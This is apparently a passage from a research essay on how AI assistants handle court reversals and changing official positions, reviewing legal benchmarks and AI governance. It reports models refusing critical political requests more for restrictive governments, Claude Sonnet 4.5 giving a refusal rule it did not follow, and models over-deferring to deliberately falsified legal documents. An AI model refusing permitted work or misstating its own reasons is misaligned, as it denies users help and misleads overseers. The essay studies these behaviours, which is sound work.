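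Earlier trends in public opinion were a somewhat better guide to how long a reversal would last. Support for same-sex marriage had risen for years before *Obergefell*, while support for the death penalty was close to half and not falling when *Furman* was decided. In a Pew Research Center survey published three weeks before the admissions ruling, 50% of Americans disapproved of selective colleges considering race and 33% approved, which suggested that the ruling would not face a revolt like the one after *Furman*. But *Roe* was overturned despite majority support. In 1972 Gallup found that 64% of Americans would leave the decision on abortion to a woman and her doctor, and most still opposed overturning *Roe* fifty years later. After *Brown*, national opinion mattered less than the views of the white Southerners who ran the schools.

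Professional opinion about a ruling does not reliably predict whether it will last. Law reviews attacked *Gobitis*, and a committee of the American Bar Association filed briefs for the children both in that case and in *Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Gobitis*. But the bar association's journal also printed a great deal of criticism of *Brown*, and in 1959 Herbert Wechsler of Columbia University argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that the decision lacked a neutral principle. *Brown* still stands, and few lawyers now defend Wechsler's conclusion.

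Asking who could undo a change, and how fast, helps more than looking for pending appeals, which would not have helped with the seven Supreme Court rulings because they were final. State legislatures could respond to *Furman* within months. Members of the Psychiatric Association could have overturned their board's decision by a vote, and in the first weeks nobody knew whether they would. Undoing *Obergefell* would require a new majority of justices or a constitutional amendment.

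Nine cases are too few to test any of these signs, and anyone who knows the outcomes can always find a sign that fits. The most important fact about *Gobitis*, that three justices privately doubted their own votes, was not public in the first month. An assistant can reasonably say that Supreme Court holdings are seldom overturned and that legislatures have a clear way around this ruling, but it should not predict how long the ruling will last.

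### An assistant in 1941

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness had asked an assistant in May 1941, "Can the school expel my daughter for refusing to salute the flag?" and "Is it right to make her?"

An assistant that followed the official position would have answered the first question correctly if it kept to the holding, which allowed schools to require the salute but did not order them to. On the second question, an assistant that strictly followed that position would have said in 1941 that compulsion was right and in June 1943 that it was wrong, although the salute and the child's beliefs had not changed. A careless assistant could have repeated the sheriff's claim about traitors.

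A neutral assistant would have presented the arguments for national unity in wartime and for freedom of conscience, and could have given the same answer in both years. The hard part would have been deciding how much space to give each view. Jehovah's Witnesses were few and unpopular, so an assistant that allocated space by public acceptance would have given their view little.

An assistant that reported the change might have written:

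> As of May 1941, the US Constitution does not stop a public school from expelling a pupil who refuses to salute the flag. The Supreme Court ruled this last June, eight to one. It did not order schools to expel anyone, so you could check your state's law and ask whether your school board would let her stand quietly instead. The court did not say that refusing is disloyal. Many legal scholars have criticised the decision, but I would plan on it staying in force.

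The last sentence would still have been good advice, even though it would have turned out wrong two years later. The first public sign that the majority was breaking up came in June 1942. From October 1942, the answer also depended on the state, because West Virginia did not ask for a stay of the lower court's ruling and Witness children there went back to school.

Keeping to the evidence would also have helped an assistant with the second question. Jehovah's Witnesses were willing to stand as a mark of respect, so their refusal to salute the flag was poor evidence of disloyalty. Justice Stone had already argued in dissent that the rule forced children to express beliefs they did not hold. An assistant could have weighed that argument in 1941, two years before the Court accepted it.

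### An assistant in 1973

Three official positions were changing in 1973, and the four approaches would have handled them with very different success.

If a woman in Texas had asked an AI assistant in February 1973 whether she could legally end a pregnancy, its answer would have been nearly the same whether it followed *Roe* or only reported it. The state's ban was no longer enforceable, though she might still have struggled to find a clinic. Even an assistant that stayed neutral on the morality of abortion would have needed to tell her this.

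Anyone asked that spring whether America had abolished the death penalty should have explained that the court had struck down the existing laws, that only two justices had rejected the penalty altogether, that Florida had already passed a new law, and that no one yet knew whether the court would accept it. A simple yes would have been hasty. The evidence on whether executions deter murder was inconclusive both before and after *Furman*, so an assistant that kept to the evidence would have had no reason to change that part of its answer.

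An assistant that followed the official position would have called homosexuality an illness on 14 December and changed its answer on the 15th. A neutral assistant might have presented two schools of psychiatry as equals for years, even though one relied largely on evidence from its own patients. A good report at the end of December would have mentioned the board's vote, the remaining diagnosis for people in distress and the psychoanalysts' opposition. None of these three approaches would have given much help to someone who asked in 1965, when there was no change to follow or report and most psychiatrists were on one side. An assistant that kept to the evidence could have told that person about Hooker's study, admitted that it was small, and explained that the case for calling homosexuality an illness was based on people who had gone to a psychiatrist or to prison.

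## How current models handle changes in law and official positions

Language models make two kinds of error about changes in law. They may repeat old law because most of their training text predates the change, or accept a change that never happened because a document they are given looks authoritative. Researchers have measured these errors mostly on ordinary statutes, so the results apply only indirectly to a reversal as political as *For Women Scotland*.

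### Old law from memory

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports the clearest test of whether models rely on outdated law. It used 115 questions about German legal provisions that changed after 1 November 2024, too late to be in the training data of the two models tested. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. German law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email is now valid.

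Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions. Many had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well. The model's legal reasoning was never fully correct, and it never declined to answer, although the prompt told it to say when it had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome on only 24% of the questions but declined to answer 22 times.

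Web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 surprisingly little, raising its score to 47%, though Claude reached 63%. A purpose-built tool that retrieved only the statute text in force on the date given in the question raised ChatGPT-5.1's score to 83%. Even with this tool, the reasoning was fully correct on only about half of the questions.

Searching the open web falls short partly because much of the web is also out of date. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports that a third of the published legal answers it examined cite a law no longer in force. Similarly, a search in May 2025 for advice on single-sex changing rooms could have returned years of leaflets based on the equality commission's old code.

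Models can also get a legal change wrong years after it happens. In 2018 India amended its Specific Relief Act so that courts must usually order a party who breaks a contract to carry it out, which was previously at the judge's discretion. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the search assistant Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 contract-law questions. On the first twenty, about long-settled rules for forming a contract, they scored between 80% and 100%. On ten questions about the amendment and related rulings, they scored 70%, 60% and 50%.

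John and colleagues suspect that the volume of older judgments outweighs the amendment, but ten questions are too few to show this. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The assistants also scored only 80%, 70% and 60% on ten questions about damages and contract terms, which are mostly old law. Each assistant got just one more question right there than on the amendment.

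The audit's findings on confidence are more worrying. Meta AI gave a wrong answer while rating its confidence at nine or ten out of ten on 19 of the 60 questions. Perplexity did so on nine questions and ChatGPT on four. One of Meta AI's errors involved a real reversal. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question open. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at ten. The prompt may have encouraged this certainty, since it told each assistant to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

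### Reading the decision that made the change

A model given the new decision may still fail to work out what changed. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one, as *Barnette* overruled *Gobitis*. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. The three tasks were to name every case the court had overruled, to confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one, and to reject the impossible claim that the earlier case overruled the later one.

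| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The two strongest models failed differently when asked to confirm an overruling. GPT-5 answered 55 times that the court had not overruled the earlier case, although the text showed that it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, which is unhelpful but safer. Their perfect scores on the impossible claim mean little, because comparing the two dates is enough to reject it. GPT-5 also did much better on modern opinions than on old ones. It named every overruled case in 82% of the pairs decided since 1954, but in only 35% of the 17 pairs from before 1882.

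Because the models were given the decision, this study measures how well they read it, not how outdated their memory was. Newer models probably read better, but the result is still a warning for developers who expect retrieval to solve the whole problem. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a Korean benchmark, describes a related finding from an earlier test, LawShift, in which models often failed to adjust their judgments after legislators revised a statute.

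### New law applied to old events

More recent models often make the opposite mistake, applying the newest law to events it does not govern. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but those statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on samples from about 52,000 Chinese judgments. Every model scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when an older statute did.

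The same models could identify which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. They mostly failed to check which statute applied. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on older-law cases from 13% to 50% at its medium reasoning setting, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 1% to 11% at its maximum setting.

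Web search can make models more likely to apply the current version of a law to a case governed by an earlier one. Prior and colleagues tested newer models on German cases governed by earlier versions of a statute. In one, a police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, five months before the law let officers do so without a judge. ChatGPT-5.2 got 50% of the single-provision outcomes right from memory and 47% with web search, perhaps because search engines mostly return the current text. A date-filtered tool raised its score to 73%.

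Models are also worse at identifying the right version of a law than at checking a version they are given. In *LexKairos* (2026), by Li, Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on correctly judged whether a given version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date 91% and 93% of the time. When they had to name the version themselves, they were correct 59% and 61% of the time.

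An amendment usually applies only from its start date, so an assistant that always preferred the latest law would give wrong answers about many older disputes. An assistant would also need to tell amendments from court rulings. The justices in *For Women Scotland* declared what the Equality Act had always meant, so their reading generally covers events before April 2025 as well.

Using the wrong version of a law does not always change the answer. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from Thai court decisions, giving them either the law in force at the time or today's text. With today's text, the models scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 where the rule itself had changed, and no lower where only the wording had. In the same paper, 33 current models could search the law as it stood on the right date, and even the best scored only 7.78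 out of 10.

### False changes that look official

The standard remedy for a model's outdated memory is to give it a document and train it to rely on that document. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong document can make a model much less accurate. The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how EU legal acts affect one another, such as whether one act repeals another or extends its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly without documents and 97.5% with the right ones. With misleading documents it scored 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

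Molfetta and colleagues built those documents to mislead, using another model to alter dates, the scope of a rule or the relationship between two acts so that the text suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that looked misleading, but they rarely did so successfully. Few users will meet documents this carefully falsified, and the models date from 2025, so the 14% is closer to a worst case than to an everyday error rate.

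To compare models, Molfetta and colleagues calculate an index of over-deference. If G is a model's accuracy with genuine documents and M its accuracy with misleading ones, the index is 1 − (G − M)/(1 − M). A low value means the model follows misleading documents almost as readily as genuine ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, G was 0.925 and M was 0.134, so the index is 1 − 0.791/0.866, or about 8.7%.

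The index is a flawed measure of resistance. It equals the model's error rate with genuine documents divided by its error rate with misleading ones, so a model that makes many mistakes with genuine documents can appear resistant. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 46.9%, partly because it got 32% of the questions wrong even with genuine documents. Its accuracy with misleading documents was also 32%, which is better than GPT-OSS 120B's 13% but not far above guessing.

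Molfetta and colleagues argue that law is especially vulnerable because a model can't check a legal rule against physical reality. Some of their results fit this. When given misleading documents, GPT-OSS 120B scored 55% on medical questions, far higher than on EU law. But Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 19% on the medical questions too, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model will resist a misleading page about health, such as the CDC's page on vaccines.

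It isn't obvious what the models should have done. If a regulation's expiry date is 2019 in a document but 2021 in the model's memory, the document is usually right, and a model that always relied on its memory would do poorly on the German questions. An assistant that rejected the *For Women Scotland* judgment in April 2025 because it contradicted fourteen years of official guidance would have been badly wrong. The assistant needs to check a document's source, for example by looking for the judgment on the court's website, and to say when it can't confirm a change.

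### Which sources models believe

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of invented facts, each labelled with an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Most rarely chose the option to say the question couldn't be answered, although they had no way to tell which table was right.

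Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's table over one from social media. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media table twice, every model favoured it, even though the second copy added no new source. When they attributed a single table to two social media users, the models mostly still favoured the government's. The models were therefore responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

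Both habits could cause trouble after a reversal. A model that favours government sources might accept the CDC's new page because it comes from an agency. A model swayed by repetition might reject the same page because dozens of sites carry the doctors' reply, which would be the right answer for a bad reason. The same model might also have believed the many inaccurate news reports about *For Women Scotland* over the single judgment. The models tested were mostly small or older, and because the facts were invented, they could judge claims only by their source. Current assistants with real documents may do better.

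Users may also ask for a holding that doesn't exist. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took 5,314 passages from US court opinions, removed each court's short summary of a case it cited, and asked models to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 passages the right holding was not on the list, so the correct answer was "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding anyway in 38% of these, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. The models were recent when tested in October 2026, but most were cheap ones on low reasoning settings. No part of *For Women Scotland* covers amateur leagues, but a secretary who asked such a model which part does might well have received a confident answer.

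A second model can catch some of these errors. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when one of these agreed cut its wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. But the share of items sent to a person for checking even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. After a reversal, this seems worthwhile because a false statement of the law does more harm than an unnecessary check.

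### Contested questions after a ruling

A model's opinions on disputed rulings may depend more on its training text than on public opinion. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, whether they supported the court's decision in 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They compared the answers with surveys of at least 1,500 people per case and with the slant of documents in large public training datasets. The models' answers closely matched the slant of the documents but did not strongly match the survey responses.

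This is a correlation. Xu and colleagues didn't compare answers from before and after a ruling, and only two of the eight models had trained on exactly the collections they examined. If the pattern holds, though, a reversal could change a model's moral answers without anyone deciding that it should. The training data for a model built a year after a ruling will include a year of new policies, press releases and legal advice written on the assumption that the ruling stands. The developer might not notice that the model's answers about fairness had shifted too.

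Models are also a poor guide to how opinion has changed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) had models estimate how adults in a given country and year answered survey questions on homosexuality and abortion. The estimates were more reliable across countries than over time, which is one more reason for an assistant to look up surveys with known dates.

When a campaign group posts a chatbot's bad answer about a ruling, the developer should look into it, but one answer doesn't show how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong. Readers can't tell how many questions the group asked before it got that answer, how it worded them, or whether the chatbot makes equally bad mistakes that favor the other side.

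### What today's models can do reliably

Current models seem able to maintain neutrality on the moral question more reliably than any other position. Several leading models did well on political even-handedness in Anthropic's 2025 test, but that test did not cover reversals, and Xu and colleagues' findings are a reason to check whether models stay neutral after a year of one-sided new text.

Models can follow a new official position fairly well if they have the right official text and the date. Without these they are unreliable, because older models keep applying the old law and newer ones apply the new law too readily. In the German test, correct outcomes often came with faulty reasoning even when models had the right text, so a user who needs to explain a decision to members or a court should still read the source.

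Reporting the change is harder, because the assistant must also identify what the court left open and whether the decision still stands. Meta AI's error about the recalled Indian judgment and the invented matches in Demir's test both concern these details. A model with good sources can probably produce a decent report of a famous ruling, but nobody should assume it will do so for an obscure one.

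Models have a mixed record of keeping to the evidence. Most assistants did well in the vaccine audit, but a model that answers well from memory can do badly when given a misleading document, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Until newer models pass a similar test, keeping to the evidence is safest on subjects with a large and consistent body of research, where a single conflicting document should stand out.

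### A test for reversals

Existing benchmarks don't directly measure how models handle legal reversals. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it uses. That is slightly overstated, since their list includes the German and Chinese tests by Prior and Huang, which do score the choice of version. But a test for reversals also has to check that a model's moral and factual answers stay the same when only the law has changed.

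Such a test could reuse the paired rulings from an invented country that help a developer check for selective flags. Suppose the court upholds a photo identification rule for voters in one version and strikes it down in the other. For each version, the tester asks "Do I need photo identification to vote next month?" and "Is it fair to require it?" The answer to the first question should differ between the versions, but the answer to the second normally should not.

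The tester would ask the same questions several times, changing only the documents that the model can see. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this approach to test whether models can tell if a legal clause is in force. It also compares the models with a simple lookup in a register of amendments, which uses no language model. If the lookup does as well as the assistant, the assistant has added nothing in judging whether a clause is in force.

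| Documents the model can see | Good answer on the law | Good answer on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance from before the ruling | The old position, with its date | The starting point for comparison |
| The ruling | The new position, limited to the holding | No change unless the ruling offers a relevant argument |
| The ruling and ten copies of a news report that exaggerates it | The same as with the ruling alone | The same as with the ruling alone |
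| A forged ruling and a court register that does not list it | The old position, with a warning | No change |

Real rulings should make up the other half of the test, because invented ones come without years of public argument. They should include decisions that pleased the left, decisions that pleased the right and some that hardly anyone disputes. Testers could give a model only the documents available the day before a ruling, then those available a month later, and compare its answers. A developer could also put the same questions to model versions trained before and after the ruling. Some questions should be about events before the ruling, some about another country and some about a point the court left open. The test should also include agency reversals, both with and without new evidence.

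Nobody has to agree on the right answers to the moral questions, because graders only record whether the model's answer moved towards the court. Graders should not know which version of the case they are reading. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so testers should reword and repeat each question, as Xu and colleagues did by collecting 30 answers per case from each model. Repeating a question without changing the documents shows how much of the movement is noise.

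Suppose a model's view of fairness moves towards the court in 30 of 100 cases when the ruling pleases conservatives, and in 10 of 100 when it pleases progressives. The model is letting courts settle moral questions in about a fifth of cases, and it does so 20 percentage points more often in one political direction. The margin of error on that gap is roughly 11 points with 100 cases on each side, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If there were only ten cases on each side, as few as the Indian audit had on recent changes, the margin would be about 34 points and the developer could learn almost nothing from the same gap.

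## Who decides what an assistant says after a reversal

A developer that runs such a test and finds its model's answers shifting towards the court's position has to decide whether to correct the shift. At present almost nobody else can make that decision. But governments, the businesses that deploy a model, its users and the wider public all have some influence, and each has a case for having more.

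### Developers

Developers choose the training text, write the behaviour specification and can change a model's standing instructions overnight. In March 2026 OpenAI explained how it revises its specification, the Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and people from across the company approve the final version. Staff usually aim to describe how models should behave up to three months ahead. Most revisions follow public complaints, problems that staff notice, new safety policies or new products.

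A court ruling is not on that list and rarely needs to be. The Model Spec has general rules for factual and moral questions, so a ruling should change what the model says about the law without changing the rules. This helps because OpenAI revises the Model Spec irregularly. It recorded three revisions between September and December 2025 in its release notes, then none until August 2026.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions at five levels, and higher levels override lower ones. "Developer" here means a business that builds on OpenAI's models.

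| Level | Who can change the rule | A rule that could matter after a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the document | Never help to manipulate the political views of a particular group |
| System | OpenAI, including through standing instructions | Comply with local law |
| Developer | The business deploying the model | Give legal information, but not definitive legal advice |
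| User | The user or the business, by saying so explicitly | Stay objective on disputed questions |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Tone and style |

Under these rules, a club secretary could tell the model to argue that the Supreme Court was wrong, because users can override the default of objectivity. The secretary could not make it give definitive legal advice, but a law firm building its own assistant could.

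OpenAI has also committed to disclosing changes made to comply with local law. If the law requires the model to omit something, the model should say so in each response, naming the type of information and the reason. It should also identify anything it adds. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies this to national versions of ChatGPT, such as one the company is piloting for students in Estonia. Localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

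These commitments work best when a statute bans some content. It is less clear how they apply to the name "Gulf of Mexico", which could count as language or as substance. The duty to tell users in each response also does not clearly cover informal pressure, such as a minister's phone call that leads a developer to soften an answer, because no law required the change. OpenAI promises to be open about other significant changes to its models' behaviour, but in much vaguer terms.

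The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that only they can correct a model on the day of a judgment, and customers and courts can hold them responsible for mistakes. Users who dislike one company's choices can also switch to another, though this is a weak check when people can't see those choices. The main objection is that nobody elected these companies, and a few of them answer questions for a large share of the world.

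### Governments

An elected government has a mandate that no company has, and its courts and legislature determine what the law is. But some governments have tried to influence much more than a model's account of the law.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order covers purchasing, so it does not apply to companies that don't sell to the government. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that mostly requires paperwork. Agencies must write the principles into contracts, and vendors must supply documents about the model and give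 users a way to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

Official demands on AI can also reverse abruptly. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that made advancing equity part of federal AI policy, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A developer that trained its models to please the federal government would have had to retrain them less than two years later.

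State attorneys general have applied pressure too. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal documents and suggested the companies might have deceived consumers. That December, dozens of attorneys general from both parties asked AI companies for safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The December request was meant to protect users from harm, whereas Bailey wanted a different answer to a political question.

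The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI and took comments until the end of the month, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that a company could break the ban on deceptive practices by steering answers towards goals that users did not request and would not expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly distorts factual answers to correct "historical injustices". A company could protect itself by disclosing its model's aims, but only if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to affect what customers expect.

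The part about disclosure could help after a reversal, because users would know what to expect if a developer had disclosed that its model follows the courts on the law and stays neutral on fairness. Deciding what counts as a distortion is much harder. A model that contradicted the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism would have been accurate, but its developer would have depended on the FTC, an agency of the same government, to agree.

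The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its fellow commenters urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making the agency an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", and that its vagueness would help officials informally pressure developers. The FTC's standard might also change with each president. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the two commissioners, both Republicans, approved the proposal at the direction of an executive order, and that commissioners whom a president can remove at will are likely to follow the president's priorities.

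Developers in the United States have fairly good legal grounds for resisting an order to change a moral or political answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) it held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. How far these protections cover text that a model writes is less certain. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. An FTC policy statement explains how the agency reads the law but does not bind the courts.

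China regulates answers directly. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that the state considers a threat to national unity or its political system. A 2024 technical standard required providers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Providers also had to keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. A provider under such rules has to follow the official position on moral and political questions as well as legal ones, so its model has to change if the government reverses itself.

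Governments could improve assistants' legal answers without dictating them. In the German test, models did far better with a tool that found the right version of a statute than with ordinary web search. If a government published its laws and judgments in a form that any developer could search by date and territory, it would help models report the next reversal correctly.

### Ten models and ten governments

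A government's restrictions may affect AI assistants' answers far outside its territory. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms, looked for this effect. For its paper *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia sent requests about ten places to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) punish criticism of the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no laws against it or rarely enforce them.

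The study's seven requests included a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion on whether to support a government. Each request targeted four leaders or institutions per place and was repeated five times, producing 13,524 answers. The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. They refused 41% of opinion questions for both groups.

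The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain because each group has only five places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive governments, with a margin of error from under 3 to 27. Speech laws can't fully explain the gap, because Taiwan has no enforced law of this kind yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above at least one of the restrictive five. Models may be reacting to topics presented as sensitive in their training text, and Taiwan's status is very sensitive to China.

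The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and its stated reason was that it refused such requests about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made flyers against President Trump and King Charles in all five attempts. A user who asks a model why its answer has changed since a ruling may also get a plausible rule that the model does not follow.

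The Board could not tell whether the gap came from training text, later training or deliberate restrictions. Calvert (2026) points out in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the Board at least measured a real problem, whereas all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 supports the training-text explanation. ChatGPT told its researchers in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition (*AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech*, 2026). The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

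After a reversal, a government's new position could spread abroad in the same way. If thousands of British organisations publish policies based on *For Women Scotland*, a later model might give a club in Dublin an answer shaped by British law. Nobody would have asked for this, so the developer would have no government request to refuse and would have to look for the error itself.

### Businesses and users

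A business that deploys a model can give it instructions that outrank the user's. The business often knows better than the developer what its users need. A charity that advises amateur clubs could tell its assistant to quote the regulator's latest guidance, give its date and refer anyone with a live dispute to a solicitor. That assistant would probably serve the secretary better than a general-purpose chatbot would.

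But the secretary may not know whose instructions the assistant is following. Suppose a sport's governing body has just excluded trans women and tells its help-desk assistant to present only the arguments for the exclusion. OpenAI's rules give partial protection, since a model should not quietly apply an instruction in a way that misleads the user. In OpenAI's example, a business tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles before giving kilometres. The help-desk assistant could say it can explain only the governing body's policy. The protection is weaker if the business marks its instructions as confidential. A better rule for disputed rulings would let a business narrow the subject or defend its own policy, but require the assistant to make clear whose position it is giving.

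Users have the strongest claim to decide the form of the answer, because they know what they need it for. A law student preparing for a debate may want the best case against the judgment, and a busy secretary may want two sentences. Letting users decide more than that is risky when they cannot tell what they are giving up. Someone who tells an assistant to ignore the Supreme Court has probably understood the consequences, but a user who has only sounded angry about the ruling in earlier conversations has not asked for a different account of the law, and it would be sycophantic for the assistant to give one. OpenAI usefully distinguishes between tone, which a user can change by implication, and factual stance, which a user must explicitly ask to change.

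### Asking the public

Consultation could give a developer's choices some of the legitimacy they lack. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an attempt to compare the company's Model Spec with public opinion. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Model Spec.

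OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could have produced some of the agreement regardless of the Model Spec.

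OpenAI included improvements based on the exercise in its 12 September 2025 revision of the document. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass manipulation. Participants also supported erotica for adults, on which OpenAI postponed a decision. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with its final proposals, and it acknowledged that a partly automated process may not seem legitimate enough.

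*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gave the public a larger role. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a model and voted on them using Polis, an online deliberation platform. The researchers then trained a model on the principles that won broad support. It performed about as well as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is "a kind of rule by the majority", because the winning principles govern the model even when the person using it voted against them.

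The objection matters less if the public decides how the model should behave rather than which moral view it should hold. Most people on the losing side of a vote could accept a model that explains both sides and gives no verdict, but far fewer could accept one that says the court was right.

A developer would do better to consult the public before a ruling than in the month after it, when people would be celebrating or furious and many would be mistaken about what the court had decided. It could write paired invented rulings, like those in the test for reversals, show each version to half the participants, and ask them all whether an assistant should then change its answer about fairness. If both halves favoured the same rule, the developer could adopt it before anyone knew which side would benefit from the next ruling.

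### When the developer is part of the reversal

A reversal affects AI developers as it does other institutions. Meta and Google both make language models. Meta was one of the large companies that cut back their diversity programmes, and Google relabelled the Gulf of Mexico on its maps. If a user asks one of their models whether such changes were justified, the company that trained the model has already made one of them.

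A developer has a conflict of interest when it decides what its assistant says after a ruling. Its lawyers warn it about the same risks that other companies' lawyers do. It may also sell to the government that wants the new position to prevail, or need that government's permission to build a data centre. If it responds by training its model to state the new position without qualification and mention critics only when asked, it has joined the cascade that the model should have described. The press and the public can criticise another company's change of policy, but they would have difficulty noticing this one.

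Pressure can also make a model say less. A developer that fears both a federal agency and a state attorney general may decide it is safest for the model to refuse questions about a disputed ruling. Users would then lose the legal facts as well as the model's opinion.

Developers may not give in, despite the conflict. They sell to people on both sides of most disputes and in many countries, so they would lose customers if they became known for changing answers to suit one government. Their employees may also dislike a ruling and push the model's answers the other way. Because these pressures work in opposite directions, an outsider who sees only that an answer has changed can't tell why. A model might have switched to "biological sex" because the court used the phrase, because a minister complained or because the new training text used it often.

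The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or informal pressure has influenced a response. Google, Meta and X already publish figures on government requests to remove content, but for language models such disclosure is still mostly a proposal. OpenAI has promised some of it for cases where the law requires its models to omit something.

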